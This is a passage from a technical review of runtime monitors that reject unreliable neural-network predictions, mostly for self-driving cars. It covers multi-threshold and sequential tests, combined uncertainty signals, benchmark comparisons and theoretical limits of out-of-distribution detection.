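An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two raises the cost by only about 9%, but one that is wrong by a factor of ten more than doubles it. If the true ratio is 10, using no monitor would have a lower cost, and if it is 1,000, rejecting every prediction would have a lower cost, at 9,800 units.

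The reply therefore works only if engineers can get the ratio roughly right, and a single ratio for all errors may be too crude for that. Ferreira and colleagues describe earlier work in which an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. They suggest using hazard analysis to find such conditions, but when they wrote their survey, they knew of no one who had tried this for monitors of neural networks.

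## The case for monitors with more than one threshold or signal

With better measures, guaranteed error rates or cost-based thresholds, the monitor still computes one number for each prediction, compares it with one threshold, and accepts or rejects the prediction. It treats a prediction just below the threshold the same as one far below it, and it doesn't use the previous frame, the weather or the other sensors. The argument for a different design is that this one discards information the system already has. When correct and wrong predictions share an uncertainty value, the monitor could look for more evidence before accepting or rejecting them.

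### A third verdict

In the clear-weather example, no single threshold can keep both false alarms and misses to 5%, but a monitor with two thresholds can. It accepts predictions with values below 0.355, rejects those above 1.645, and reports the rest as uncertain. It accepts only 10 of the 200 errors and rejects 490 of the 9,800 correct predictions.

The drawback is that 31% of the correct predictions and 31% of the wrong ones stay undecided, about 3,050 and 62 respectively. Errors make up 2% of this group, the same share as among all 10,000 predictions, so the monitor hasn't helped separate correct predictions from wrong ones here. The benefit depends entirely on how the system handles these undecided cases.

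*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* builds a monitor with three possible outputs from neuron activations. For each class, engineers record one layer's neuron values for the training images the network correctly assigned to that class and, separately, for those it wrongly assigned to it. They then draw boxes around clusters of values in each group, as in the box monitor that Hashemi and colleagues describe. During operation, the monitor checks a new input against the boxes for the predicted class. It accepts an input that falls only in a box of correct examples and reports uncertainty if the input falls in boxes of both kinds. It rejects everything else, including inputs outside all the boxes.

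The paper's worked example has two neurons. Four correct examples have the values (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71), and two errors have the values (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A single box around the correct examples would also contain both errors, so the monitor would treat any input resembling the errors as uncertain. Clustering the correct examples removes this overlap by producing two small boxes with the errors in the gap between them. The monitor then also rejects a new input at (0.58, 0.56), which is outside both small boxes but would be inside the single large one.

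In tests with handwritten digits, smaller clusters removed the uncertain verdicts in most cases. According to the paper, clusters can also become too small. If a cluster shrinks to a single training example, its box will match almost no new inputs. If smaller boxes catch more abnormal inputs but also reject more normal ones, the boxes cannot separate the two groups, and the original trade-off remains.

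### What to do with uncertain predictions

The paper does not specify how a system should react. A car could slow down, consult another sensor or ask a person. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies systems that either make a prediction or pass the input to a human expert or a stronger model. The system receives the right answer only when it passes the input on, so each request for help also provides a labelled example for adjusting the threshold.

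The cost rule extends to this choice. Suppose that consulting costs c_Q and always gives the right answer. For a prediction with error probability p, consulting is cheaper than both accepting and rejecting when

c_Q / c_M < p < 1 − c_Q / c_F

If a miss carries a penalty of 100, a false alarm 1, and consulting a second sensor or a person 0.1, the monitor should consult whenever the probability of error is between 0.1% and 90%. In the clear-weather example, it would consult on about 7,000 of the 10,000 predictions, and the total penalty would fall from 4,300 to about 820. A second sensor might handle that many requests, but a person could not, because a car that processes ten images a second makes 10,000 predictions in about 17 minutes.

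Even an imperfect second check can help if its mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty value. Suppose it catches 90% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of correct predictions. If it decides every case with an uncertainty value between 0.355 and 1.645, the whole system misses 16 errors and raises about 800 false alarms. A single threshold that missed 16 errors would raise about 2,700 false alarms.

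### A threshold for each situation

A monitor can also switch between thresholds as conditions change. Suppose the car makes 10,000 predictions in clear weather and 10,000 in rain that raises all uncertainty values by 0.8, with 200 errors in each. A single threshold of about 2.17 keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, but the rate is 1.5% in clear weather, where the monitor misses 114 errors, and 8.5% in rain, where it misses 53. With separate thresholds of 1.645 for clear weather and 2.445 for rain, the false-alarm rate is 5% in both conditions and the monitor misses 72 errors in each.

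This works only if the car can detect rain reliably. If it mistakes clear weather for rain, it applies the higher threshold and misses 134 of the 200 errors. If it mistakes rain for clear weather, it raises false alarms on 20% of correct predictions. The car should therefore detect rain with something other than the monitored network, such as a rain sensor on the windscreen. Engineers also need separate data for choosing the threshold in each situation, and they have to test whether a threshold chosen in one kind of rain works in another.

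Some signals are always available to a monitor, including the class the network predicted and, for a robot, the time spent on the task so far. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring* chooses the cluster size separately for each class, which gave higher F1 scores in its digit tests than one setting for all classes. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* varies its threshold over time because failure scores naturally change during a run.

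A monitor can also compare each confidence value with recent ones. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) studies programs that follow one object through a video. Some objects are easier to follow than others, so a confidence value that is normal in one video may be a bad sign in another. One of the paper's measures divides the current confidence by its average over the last ten frames, caps the result at 1, and treats anything below 0.95 as poor tracking. A steady confidence of 0.6 scores 1, while a sudden drop from 0.8 to 0.6 scores 0.77.

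This measure can miss a gradual decline. If confidence falls by 1% per frame, the ratio stays at about 0.955, just above the limit, even though confidence halves in about 70 frames, or just over two seconds at 30 frames a second.

### Evidence from several frames

A car usually sees the same object in many frames, so the monitor can average the uncertainty values before deciding. If the network is consistently right or consistently wrong about an object, and the uncertainty values vary independently from frame to frame, averaging n frames leaves the means at 0 and 2 but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√n. With three frames, the means are 3.46 standard deviations apart, more than the 3.29 needed to keep both error rates to 5%.

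Consecutive frames are rarely independent. A pedestrian in an unusual costume looks unusual in every frame, and a raindrop can stay on the lens for seconds. If any two frames have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

which never falls below ρ. The table shows the share of errors missed when the false-alarm rate is 5%.

| Frames averaged | Independent frames | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.8 |
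|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 31% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 5% | 29% |

When the correlation is above about 0.37, no number of frames can bring both error rates down to 5%. Collecting extra frames also takes time. At ten frames a second, ten frames take about one second, which is the length of the braking delay in the Uber test vehicle.

### Checking after every frame

A monitor that waits for a fixed number of frames may react too late to an obvious failure. Checking after every frame avoids this, but each check is another chance for a false alarm. Making later checks stricter does not always keep the overall false-alarm rate within its limit. *Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026), which tests whether a mathematical model fits incoming measurements, tried this with a limit of 5%. One test allowed a 5% chance of a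 false alarm at the first check, half of that at the second, a third at the third, and so on. These chances add up to more than 5%, and the test raised a false alarm in 8.5% of 200 runs in which the model was correct.

One solution is to calibrate on whole runs. *In-Ride Alcohol-Impairment Detection in E-Scooterists with False-Alarm Control* (2026) takes the highest evidence score from each sober calibration ride and applies the conformal rule to these peaks to set the threshold. A new sober ride triggers an alarm only if its own peak exceeds the threshold, so the rule limits the chance of any false alarm during the whole ride. The new ride must be exchangeable with the calibration rides, but the scores within a ride can depend on each other in any way.

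Monroy Muñoz and colleagues use a sequential test based on betting. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each frame that tracking quality will be below an acceptable level ε. If M_t is the measured quality of frame t, between 0 and 1, the money X_t changes as follows:

X_t = X_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(ε − M_t))

The stake λ_t can depend only on earlier frames. If tracking is acceptable, meaning that the expected quality given the earlier frames is always at least ε, no betting strategy can make money on average. The probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by Ville's inequality. For a 10% limit on false alarms, the monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 10. It can check after every frame without exceeding the limit, and the frames do not have to be independent.

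Stronger evidence makes the money grow faster. With ε = 0.5 and a constant stake of 1, a quality of 0.2 multiplies the money by 1.3 in each frame and triggers an alarm after 9 frames. A quality of 0.4 multiplies it by only 1.1, so the alarm takes 25 frames.

Monroy Muñoz and colleagues tested two trackers on 50 videos from each of four datasets, and false alarms stayed below the 10% limit. The average delay before a correct alarm ranged from 21 to 178 frames, or about one to six seconds. For these results, they measured tracking quality using hand-labelled positions, which a car would not have on the road. In one video, the tracker lost a running sheep while its peak confidence remained high, so a test using that confidence collected no evidence and never raised an alarm. The 10% limit applies only to false alarms, and the number of missed failures still depends on the measure used.

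*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* shows how much the speed of an alarm can matter. It tested the betting method on a robot arm with faults such as rotated commands or a constant sideways push, and an alarm stopped the arm. Engineers could vary the amount of evidence needed early in the run without changing the final threshold.

| Evidence needed early in the run | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs that became unsafe |
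|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 46% |
| More than later | 10% | 36% |
| Same throughout | 10% | 22% |
| Less than later | 27% | 11% |

The fastest monitor prevented most unsafe runs, but its guarantee was much weaker. In practice, no fault-free run triggered an alarm. Some of the remaining unsafe runs left the permitted area within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence could build up.

Weak faults can take far longer to detect. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test to mathematical guarantees about a system's behavior. When they weakened a controller by 5%, the guarantee failed at every step, but their monitors detected this in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20%, the monitors detected the failure in all 50 runs, with a median delay of about 1,350 to 2,260 observations.

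Pooling all the evidence can also hide a failure that occurs only in certain states. In a simulated building that lost 8% of its heating, a monitor that weighted all past observations equally detected the problem in none of 50 runs. One that gave more weight to observations from similar states detected it in all 50, after a median of about 3,000 observations. A car processing ten images a second would take five minutes to collect that many.

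Limiting false alarms per run also requires defining a run. When monitoring has no fixed end, *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) limits the chance of any false alarm within a moving window, such as the next 30 days.

### Rejection rules learned from two signals

When a monitor has two uncertainty values for each prediction, engineers can set a separate threshold for each, but a learned boundary can also take their combination into account. Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2021), in *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches*, use a learned boundary for networks that predict whether a system could reach an unsafe state within a set time. An exact calculation can answer the same question, but it is often too slow to run during operation.

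Their method computes a p-value for each of the two possible answers, "safe" and "unsafe". Each p-value is roughly the share of calibration examples that fit their true answers no better than the new state fits the proposed one. The larger p-value is called credibility, and 1 minus the smaller one is called confidence, a narrower meaning than the term has elsewhere in the field. Confidence is 0.98 both when the p-values are 0.60 and 0.02 and when they are 0.03 and 0.02. In the first case one answer fits well, but in the second neither fits, which suggests an unfamiliar state. A monitor that used only confidence would treat the two cases alike.

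A second model, a support vector classifier, then learns a boundary between correct and wrong predictions in the plane formed by the two values. Because errors are rare, the training penalises a missed error more heavily than a false alarm. By default, the ratio of the two penalties equals the ratio of correct to wrong predictions, which would be 49 in the clear-weather example. This default depends on how rare errors are, not on how much harm they do, but engineers can change it.

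Bortolussi and colleagues tested the method on six simulated systems, with 10,000 test states for each. It caught all errors in five systems and 97% in the sixth, and rejected between 3.6% and 6.1% of predictions. They then selected new states that the monitor rejected, obtained the true answers from a solver or simulator, and retrained both the network and the monitor. For a cruise controller, this reduced test-set errors from 15 to 4 and rejections from 346 to 51. The monitor still caught every error, but a sample of four is weak evidence, since the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 53%.

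Bortolussi and colleagues point out that a monitor has fewer errors to learn from when the network is more accurate. Their retraining method also needs a solver or simulator that can supply the true answer. No such program can determine whether a blurred shape in a camera image is a pedestrian. Even where a solver exists, running it during operation may take too long. Labelling 100 states of the cruise controller took about a minute and a half, or roughly a second per state, while the monitor needed only a few milliseconds.

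Later work also replaces the yes-or-no prediction with an interval. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) adjusts both ends of a predicted interval so that it contains the true value with a chosen probability. If the predicted value is a safety margin, a monitor could accept when the whole interval is safe, reject when it is all unsafe, and report uncertainty when it contains both safe and unsafe values.

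### Independent checks

A second signal can add more information when it comes from a source other than the network, provided that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that, in the clear-weather example, a second measure separates correct from wrong predictions as well as the first, and that the two vary independently within each group. Averaging them reduces the misses from 72 to about 24 at the same 5% false-alarm rate. Confidence and feature distance can be combined for the same reason, but both are computed from the same network, so they may fail together.

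A monitor can also check whether successive outputs are physically possible. A pedestrian cannot vanish between two frames a tenth of a second apart, and a car cannot turn into a bicycle. The Uber system's changing classifications of the woman in Tempe were evidence that something was wrong, whatever the confidence of each one.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate obstacle check for cars that processes LiDAR data with a conventional algorithm instead of a neural network. Under stated conditions, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. A distant obstacle must therefore be taller than a near one for the guarantee to apply. Engineers can use this limit to calculate a maximum speed at which the car can still avoid a collision.

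This check can detect an object that the network missed. However, it shows only that an obstacle is present, so it would not correct a pedestrian labelled as a vehicle. An earlier version of the system could respond only by stopping the car completely. In the new design, the safety software first reports to the driving software which limit the planned action would break and requests another plan. It stops the car only if the second plan also fails the check.

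### When a better network makes its monitor less effective

Independent monitors seem to simplify safety testing. If the network causes one dangerous situation per 1,000 km and the monitor resolves 90% of them, the car should have one accident per 10,000 km. If a new version of the network halves the number of dangerous situations, the accident rate should halve too, provided the monitor still resolves 90% of those that remain.

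Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested that assumption in a driving simulator. They saved five versions of a driving network during its training and ran each through 2,400 scenarios. A separate monitor used LiDAR and conventional software to detect obstacles and apply the emergency brake. To measure its effect, they replayed each drive and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. The table compares results for the second and fifth versions, averaged over four levels of traffic.

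| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 75% | 58% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

The fifth version drove more safely by itself but crashed more often with the monitor active. Further training had removed many of the mistakes that the monitor could correct, so it could correct a smaller share of those that remained. An engineer who assumed that the monitor would still prevent the same share of crashes would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, 39% below the actual rate.

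The monitor reduced crashes for every version of the network, though the replay method ruled out crashes caused by unnecessary braking. The simulated car was also far more dangerous than a real one, and Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that such reversals are common. They conclude that a safety argument cannot rest on the assumption that reversals won't happen, so engineers need to test the network and its monitor together after every update.

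## How much of the overlap a better measure can remove

The four approaches imply different limits on how much a better uncertainty measure can help. If the current measure ranks predictions poorly, a better one can reduce missed errors and false alarms at the same time. But if correct and wrong predictions come from inputs that look the same, no measure computed from those inputs can separate them.

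### Inputs that no measure can tell apart

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 images in the clear-weather example show a single headlight at night. The network classifies them all as "vehicle", but 20 of the headlights belong to cyclists and 980 to motorcycles. If nothing in the images distinguishes the two groups, the monitor has to treat them alike. It can accept all 1,000 predictions and miss 20 errors, or reject them all and raise 980 false alarms, twice as many as a 5% limit allows. A radar that measured speed might separate the cyclists from the motorcycles, but further analysis of the same images would not.

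Rejecting ambiguous inputs raises fewer false alarms per error caught when errors are common among those inputs. If 40 blurred shapes are each equally likely to be a pedestrian or a cyclist, rejecting all 40 catches about 20 errors and raises about 20 false alarms. The ratio is worst for rare errors that look just like many correct predictions.

The best possible measure would be the probability that the network is wrong, given everything the input contains. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other measure computed from the same input could catch more errors at the same false-alarm rate. Any overlap left under this measure can't be removed without changing the network or the sensor. Nobody can compute this measure for camera images, so researchers have to estimate the remaining overlap indirectly.

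Rabanser and Papernot do this by setting a limit on the gap in accuracy between a real monitor and one with a perfect ranking. They prove that, at any coverage,

gap ≤ ambiguity + network error + ranking error + sampling error + other causes

A new measure for the same network mainly affects ranking error, the accuracy lost because predictions are in the wrong order. Ambiguity is the probability that even the best possible classifier would be wrong, averaged over the accepted predictions. Network error is how far the network falls short of that classifier. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples. The other causes include incomplete training and changed conditions.

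The formula gives an upper limit on the gap, so its terms can add up to more than the actual gap. The terms also interact, since a stronger network often ranks its own predictions better. So an engineer can't use the formula to calculate what share of the overlap comes from the measure.

Rabanser and Papernot's experiments change one cause at a time. Monitors did worse on the CIFAR images that human labellers disagreed about most, which suggests that ambiguity contributes to the gap. Small networks had larger gaps than big ones on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged, while ensembles of five networks reduced it the most. Better ranking therefore helps, but a poor network or ambiguous images can still leave a large gap.

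Engineers also cannot rely on a network's estimate of how ambiguous an input is. *probly* tested such estimates on images that several people had labelled, where the spread of labels approximates the true probabilities of the classes. Three methods each produced a set of probability distributions that should contain the true one. For microscope images of mouse bone, with about 15 labels per image, the sets contained the labellers' distribution for only 2% to 4% of images. For MRI scans, two methods reached 23% and 27%. The third reached 83%, but its sets were much wider.

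### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliar inputs pose a further problem, because the engineer usually has no examples of them when building the monitor. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in every possible case. In the proof, a single input is familiar half the time and unfamiliar the other half, so any detector will be wrong about it half the time, whether it accepts or rejects it.

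Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be impossible even when no input is both familiar and unfamiliar. Any finite set of training images fits infinitely many ways of dividing the remaining inputs into familiar and unfamiliar, so without further assumptions, the training images do not reveal which division is correct.

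Garov and Chaudhuri also identify assumptions that make detection possible. One is that every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A monitor that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as the training set grows. However, the number of examples needed for a given false-alarm rate has no general limit unless the familiar inputs all lie within a region of known size.

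These theorems concern worst cases, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data are easier to handle than the worst case. Still, a monitor based on feature distance depends on unfamiliar inputs being far from familiar ones. A good result on one kind of unfamiliar image does not show that other kinds will also be far away.

### Comparisons from 2020 to 2022

Only experiments can show how much better measures help with ordinary errors. In 2020, Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS compared five methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*: the largest softmax output, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of seven networks, and two methods that train the network to estimate its own uncertainty. They tested them on images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs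 and German traffic signs.

They reported the share of all predictions that were wrong but accepted (the remaining error rate) and the share that were right and accepted (the remaining accuracy rate). A monitor should lower the first while keeping the second high. Ensembles gave the best results on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a monitor could cut the remaining error rate from almost 12% to 2% by letting the remaining accuracy rate fall to 75%. That means it missed about one error in six and rejected about 15% of correct predictions.

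The largest softmax output did better than Henne and colleagues expected. On traffic signs it did nearly as well as dropout and one of the trained methods, although the other methods could reduce the remaining error further. It was much less useful on CIFAR-10 with a larger network. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because one trained method, learned confidence, used this larger network while the others used a small one.

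Weiss and Tonella published a larger comparison in 2021 and repeated and extended it a year later. They tested normal and corrupted images from datasets of digits, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For the first three datasets, they compared single networks, dropout, ensembles of up to 50 networks, and Flipout, a method that replaces fixed network weights with probability distributions. For ImageNet, they used eight pretrained networks, with and without dropout. They set thresholds that gave false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on normal validation images, which made the measures easier to compare.

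The table shows their results for normal CIFAR-10 images at the 10% setting. The last column is a rough calculation from their rounded figures.

| Method | Accuracy without a monitor | Share accepted | Accuracy on accepted images | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax output | 82% | 83% | 89% | about 51% |
| Dropout, average output | 82% | 83% | 89% | about 51% |
| Ensemble, average output | 86% | 83% | 94% | about 36% |
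| Flipout, average output | 70% | 81% | 77% | about 62% |

The ensemble missed a smaller share of errors than the single network, and its false-alarm rate was no higher, between 9% and 10%. It also made fewer prediction errors, so part of the benefit came from better accuracy. An engineer who only added a new measure to the old network would not get that part of the benefit.

Other datasets showed less benefit. Weiss and Tonella ranked 15 combinations of method and measure on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs by S₁ score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on accepted images and the share of images accepted. An ensemble that used the share of members disagreeing with the overall answer had the best average rank, 2.8. The largest softmax output averaged 6.2, ahead of most dropout measures, and the Flipout measures averaged between 12 and 13. On digits, an ensemble using entropy ranked well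 below the largest softmax output, at 9.8 against 4.7. No combination was best on every dataset and at every threshold.

Weiss and Tonella recommend ensembles where there is enough computing power, and found that about 20 members were usually sufficient. Otherwise, they consider a single network's softmax output a reasonable compromise. However, the S₁ score weights accuracy and acceptance equally, so its rankings might change for a system in which a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

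### A second signal that made the ranking worse

If confidence and feature distance contain different information, combining them should reduce the overlap. *ShiftGuard* tested this in 2026 with a ResNet-18, a common image-classification network, trained on CIFAR-10. The network misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images. The study compared the largest softmax output, entropy, feature distance from the centre of the predicted class, and two combinations of these measures. Each combination was a logistic regression fitted on 1,000 separate images, 76 of which the network had misclassified.

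| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Largest output | 0.923 |
| Entropy | 0.923 |
| Largest output and entropy | 0.924 |
| Feature distance | 0.822 |
| All three | 0.881 |

Misclassified images were farther from their predicted class on average, so feature distance contained some information about errors. But adding it to the two confidence measures lowered AUROC by 0.042. The next table shows how many misclassified images each monitor accepted when all of them accepted the same share of images.

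| Share accepted | Largest output | Entropy | Feature distance | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| 70% | 43 | 43 | 157 | 111 |
| 80% | 98 | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 90% | 283 | 281 | 461 | 286 |

Combining only the largest output and entropy gave results within one error of entropy alone. When two monitors reject the same number of images, each additional error that one of them catches means one fewer false alarm. At 80% coverage, entropy, the simpler measure, missed 171 fewer errors than feature distance and therefore also raised 171 fewer false alarms.

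Averaged over all coverage levels in these results, 0.86% of the predictions accepted using entropy were wrong. Accepting images in random order would give 7.1%, and a perfect order would give about 0.26%, so entropy achieved about nine tenths of the possible improvement over random order. The remaining gap still matters at a particular threshold, since entropy accepted 281 errors at 90% coverage, where a perfect ranking would have accepted none. Some of this gap may be due to ambiguous images, since the most common mistakes were confusions between cats and dogs in images only 32 pixels wide.

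A poor ranking also makes it harder to guarantee a low error rate. *ShiftGuard* chose thresholds using Clopper–Pearson bounds, corrected for testing 315 rules. The table shows the share of test images each monitor could accept while guaranteeing at most 5% errors, for different numbers of labelled images used to choose the threshold.

| Measure | 250 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
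| Entropy | 71% | 81% | 85% |
| Feature distance | none | none | 62% |
| All three | none | 68% | 81% |

With 250 images, neither feature distance nor the three-signal combination could meet the limit at any threshold, so those monitors had to reject every prediction. With 1,000 images, entropy accepted more predictions than the combination, and its accepted predictions had a slightly lower error rate, 2.05% against 2.21%.

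*ShiftGuard* offers three possible explanations for the poor results with distance but does not test them. Distance may mostly repeat what confidence already measures. Logistic regression may also be a poor way to combine the two measures, because it fits the probability of an error and does not directly optimise the ranking. Most of the network's largest outputs are close to 1, so even a little noise from the distance measure can reorder many predictions. This would explain why the combination did worst among the most trusted half of the images, where it accepted 34 errors instead of 8. Finally, the distance measure may have been too crude, since it ignored correlations between features.

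The study covers one training run, one dataset and one network. The choice of test images probably does not explain the loss in AUROC, because resampling them gave a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049 for the loss. Another training run could still give a different result. All the images were clean, so the study does not show whether distance would help with corrupted or unfamiliar ones.

The results also suggest how much the network itself matters. At 80% coverage, entropy, one of the simplest measures, gave a remaining error rate of 1.0% and a remaining accuracy rate of 79%. Both are better than the 2% and 75% that Henne and colleagues reported for ensembles in an older benchmark on the same dataset. The newer study used a more accurate network, but the two studies also differed in other ways.

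### When a second signal helps

A more careful combination can avoid the loss that *ShiftGuard* found. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested each of five ImageNet-trained networks on 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images. Feature distance alone could perform very poorly. For one network, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.85 for the largest softmax output.

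Shin and Kim explain this by arguing that feature distance mainly reflects how clearly an input belongs to one class, which the softmax output already captures. In one test, comparing an input only with its predicted class, instead of with all the training data, improved AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined distance with the softmax output.

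The CANARY method ignores the 512 directions in which the features vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It converts this distance and the softmax output to percentiles and combines them, using the weights that give the highest AUROC on clean validation images. The softmax output received between 70% and 95% of the weight.

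CANARY's AUROC matched or exceeded that of the largest softmax output in 379 of the 385 tests and fell short by at most 0.0002 in the others. The gains were also small. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for a network whose softmax output already ranked predictions well, and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for one whose softmax output ranked them less well. If the values followed normal distributions with equal spread, as in the clear-weather example, the larger gain would reduce the miss rate from about 61% to 59% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

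Shin and Kim found that the gain was generally larger when the original ranking was worse. CANARY can't detect a confident error if the image's features are typical of the wrong class. Correct and wrong predictions then overlap in both signals, and only a different network or an outside source of information could separate them.

The broader *probly* benchmark had similar results. It compared an unmodified network with 23 alternatives on ImageNet and averaged the accuracy on accepted images over all coverage levels. The unmodified network scored 92.7%, and only six alternatives did better. An ensemble was best at 93.5%, while dropout scored 92.1%. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble raised the score from 99.3% to 99.7%, cutting the average error by more than half. As in Weiss and Tonella's study, some of this gain may come from more accurate predictions, because the score depends on both accuracy and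 ranking.

The alternatives helped more with unfamiliar images. For images very different from ImageNet, AUROC rose from 0.78 for the unmodified network to 0.82 for an ensemble and 0.83 for the best method. Replacing the softmax output is therefore more worthwhile for detecting unfamiliar inputs than for catching ordinary mistakes. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier evaluations that elaborate measures rarely beat simple ones at catching ordinary mistakes.

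A new measure can bring larger gains when the original suits the task badly. For example, Yatbaz and colleagues improved the detection of LiDAR frames with missed objects by using internal activations instead of the detector's highest confidence score.

### Language models

In comparisons on language models, simple measures also score close to elaborate ones. In one test in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), seven measures had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.72. The best, BSDetector, combines the agreement between sampled answers with the model's own assessment. Perplexity, which ranks answers in the same order as the average negative log-probability of their tokens, reached 0.71 without requiring extra answers.

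On another metric, the accuracy of accepted answers averaged over all coverage levels, perplexity scored 30% and BSDetector 26%, so which measure is better depends on the metric. Both scores are low because the model was usually wrong in this test, and ranking its answers better would not make more of them correct.

Models that match images with text give mixed results too. *ViLU* (2025) tested such a model on 13 image datasets and found that measures trained on data detected errors better than the usual softmax baseline. But on large collections of captioned images, one of the trained measures did not beat the baseline. It did not use the candidate captions, which partly determine how hard the choice is.

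A trained measure can also add information that entropy lacks. Entropy over sampled answers misses errors that a language model makes consistently, so *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines it with a correctness probe, a small model trained to predict whether an answer is right. The combination generally improved both the detection of false answers and the choice of which answers to accept.

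## What the monitor should be asked to catch

An engineer can measure overlap only after deciding which predictions the monitor should reject. So far these have mostly been the network's wrong predictions. Some researchers want the monitor to reject inputs unlike the training data, even if the network gets them right. Others want it to reject only wrong predictions that create a hazard. Ferreira and colleagues point out that an engineer can switch the target between errors and unfamiliar inputs by relabeling the test examples, without needing a new monitor or new test data.

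The labels alone can change the results. Suppose the car's network was trained to recognize vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, using data that contained no snow or animals, and it now classifies six images.

| What the camera sees | Network's answer | Uncertainty value | Unfamiliar? | Wrong? | Hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead in daylight | vehicle | 0.10 | no | no | no |
| Scarecrow in a field | pedestrian | 0.35 | yes | yes | no |
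| Pedestrian stepping into the road | vehicle | 0.40 | no | yes | yes |
| Cyclist on a path behind a fence | pedestrian | 0.60 | no | yes | no |
| Car half buried in snow | vehicle | 0.70 | yes | no | no |
| Deer in the road | vehicle | 0.80 | yes | yes | yes |

With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor accepts the first three predictions and rejects the last three. Its errors and AUROC depend on what it should catch, even though the network, uncertainty values and threshold stay the same. If it should catch unfamiliar inputs, it misses the scarecrow and raises a false alarm on the cyclist, with an AUROC of 0.78. If it should catch wrong predictions, it misses the scarecrow and the pedestrian and raises a false alarm only on the snow-covered car, with an AUROC of 0.63. If it should catch hazards, it misses only the pedestrian but raises false alarms on the cyclist and the snow-covered car, with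 an AUROC of 0.75.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Unfamiliar inputs are usually called out-of-distribution, or OOD. The best argument for rejecting them comes from how engineers establish that a system is safe. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain that every safety claim applies only under specified operating conditions, called the operational design domain, so the system has to detect when it leaves that domain. The network may still give the right answer outside it, but nobody has shown that it will. The statistical guarantees described earlier have the same limitation, since they assume that new inputs resemble the selection data.

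Engineers can also define this target without first collecting examples of the network's errors. The definition still applies after they retrain the network.

It is hard to decide which inputs count as unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a European car that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the network may have seen too few examples to learn it. A third sign may be well represented in the training data, but the network still fails to learn it because of poor training settings. Hodge and colleagues count all three as out-of-distribution in some sense, although the last could equally be called an ordinary error.

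Altered images have no natural boundary between familiar and unfamiliar either. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs by increasing amounts. The network classified 94% of the originals correctly, 80% at a brightness factor of 2, 55% at 3 and 38% at 4. If a researcher counts images at factor 2 as unfamiliar, the monitor is expected to reject them, even though the network classifies four in five correctly.

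Confidence is also a poor measure of whether an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels to assign, whereas detecting unfamiliar inputs requires knowing whether they come from a different distribution. A network that knows only cats and dogs can be uncertain about a blurred cat, even though cats are familiar, and confident about an aeroplane that happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs.

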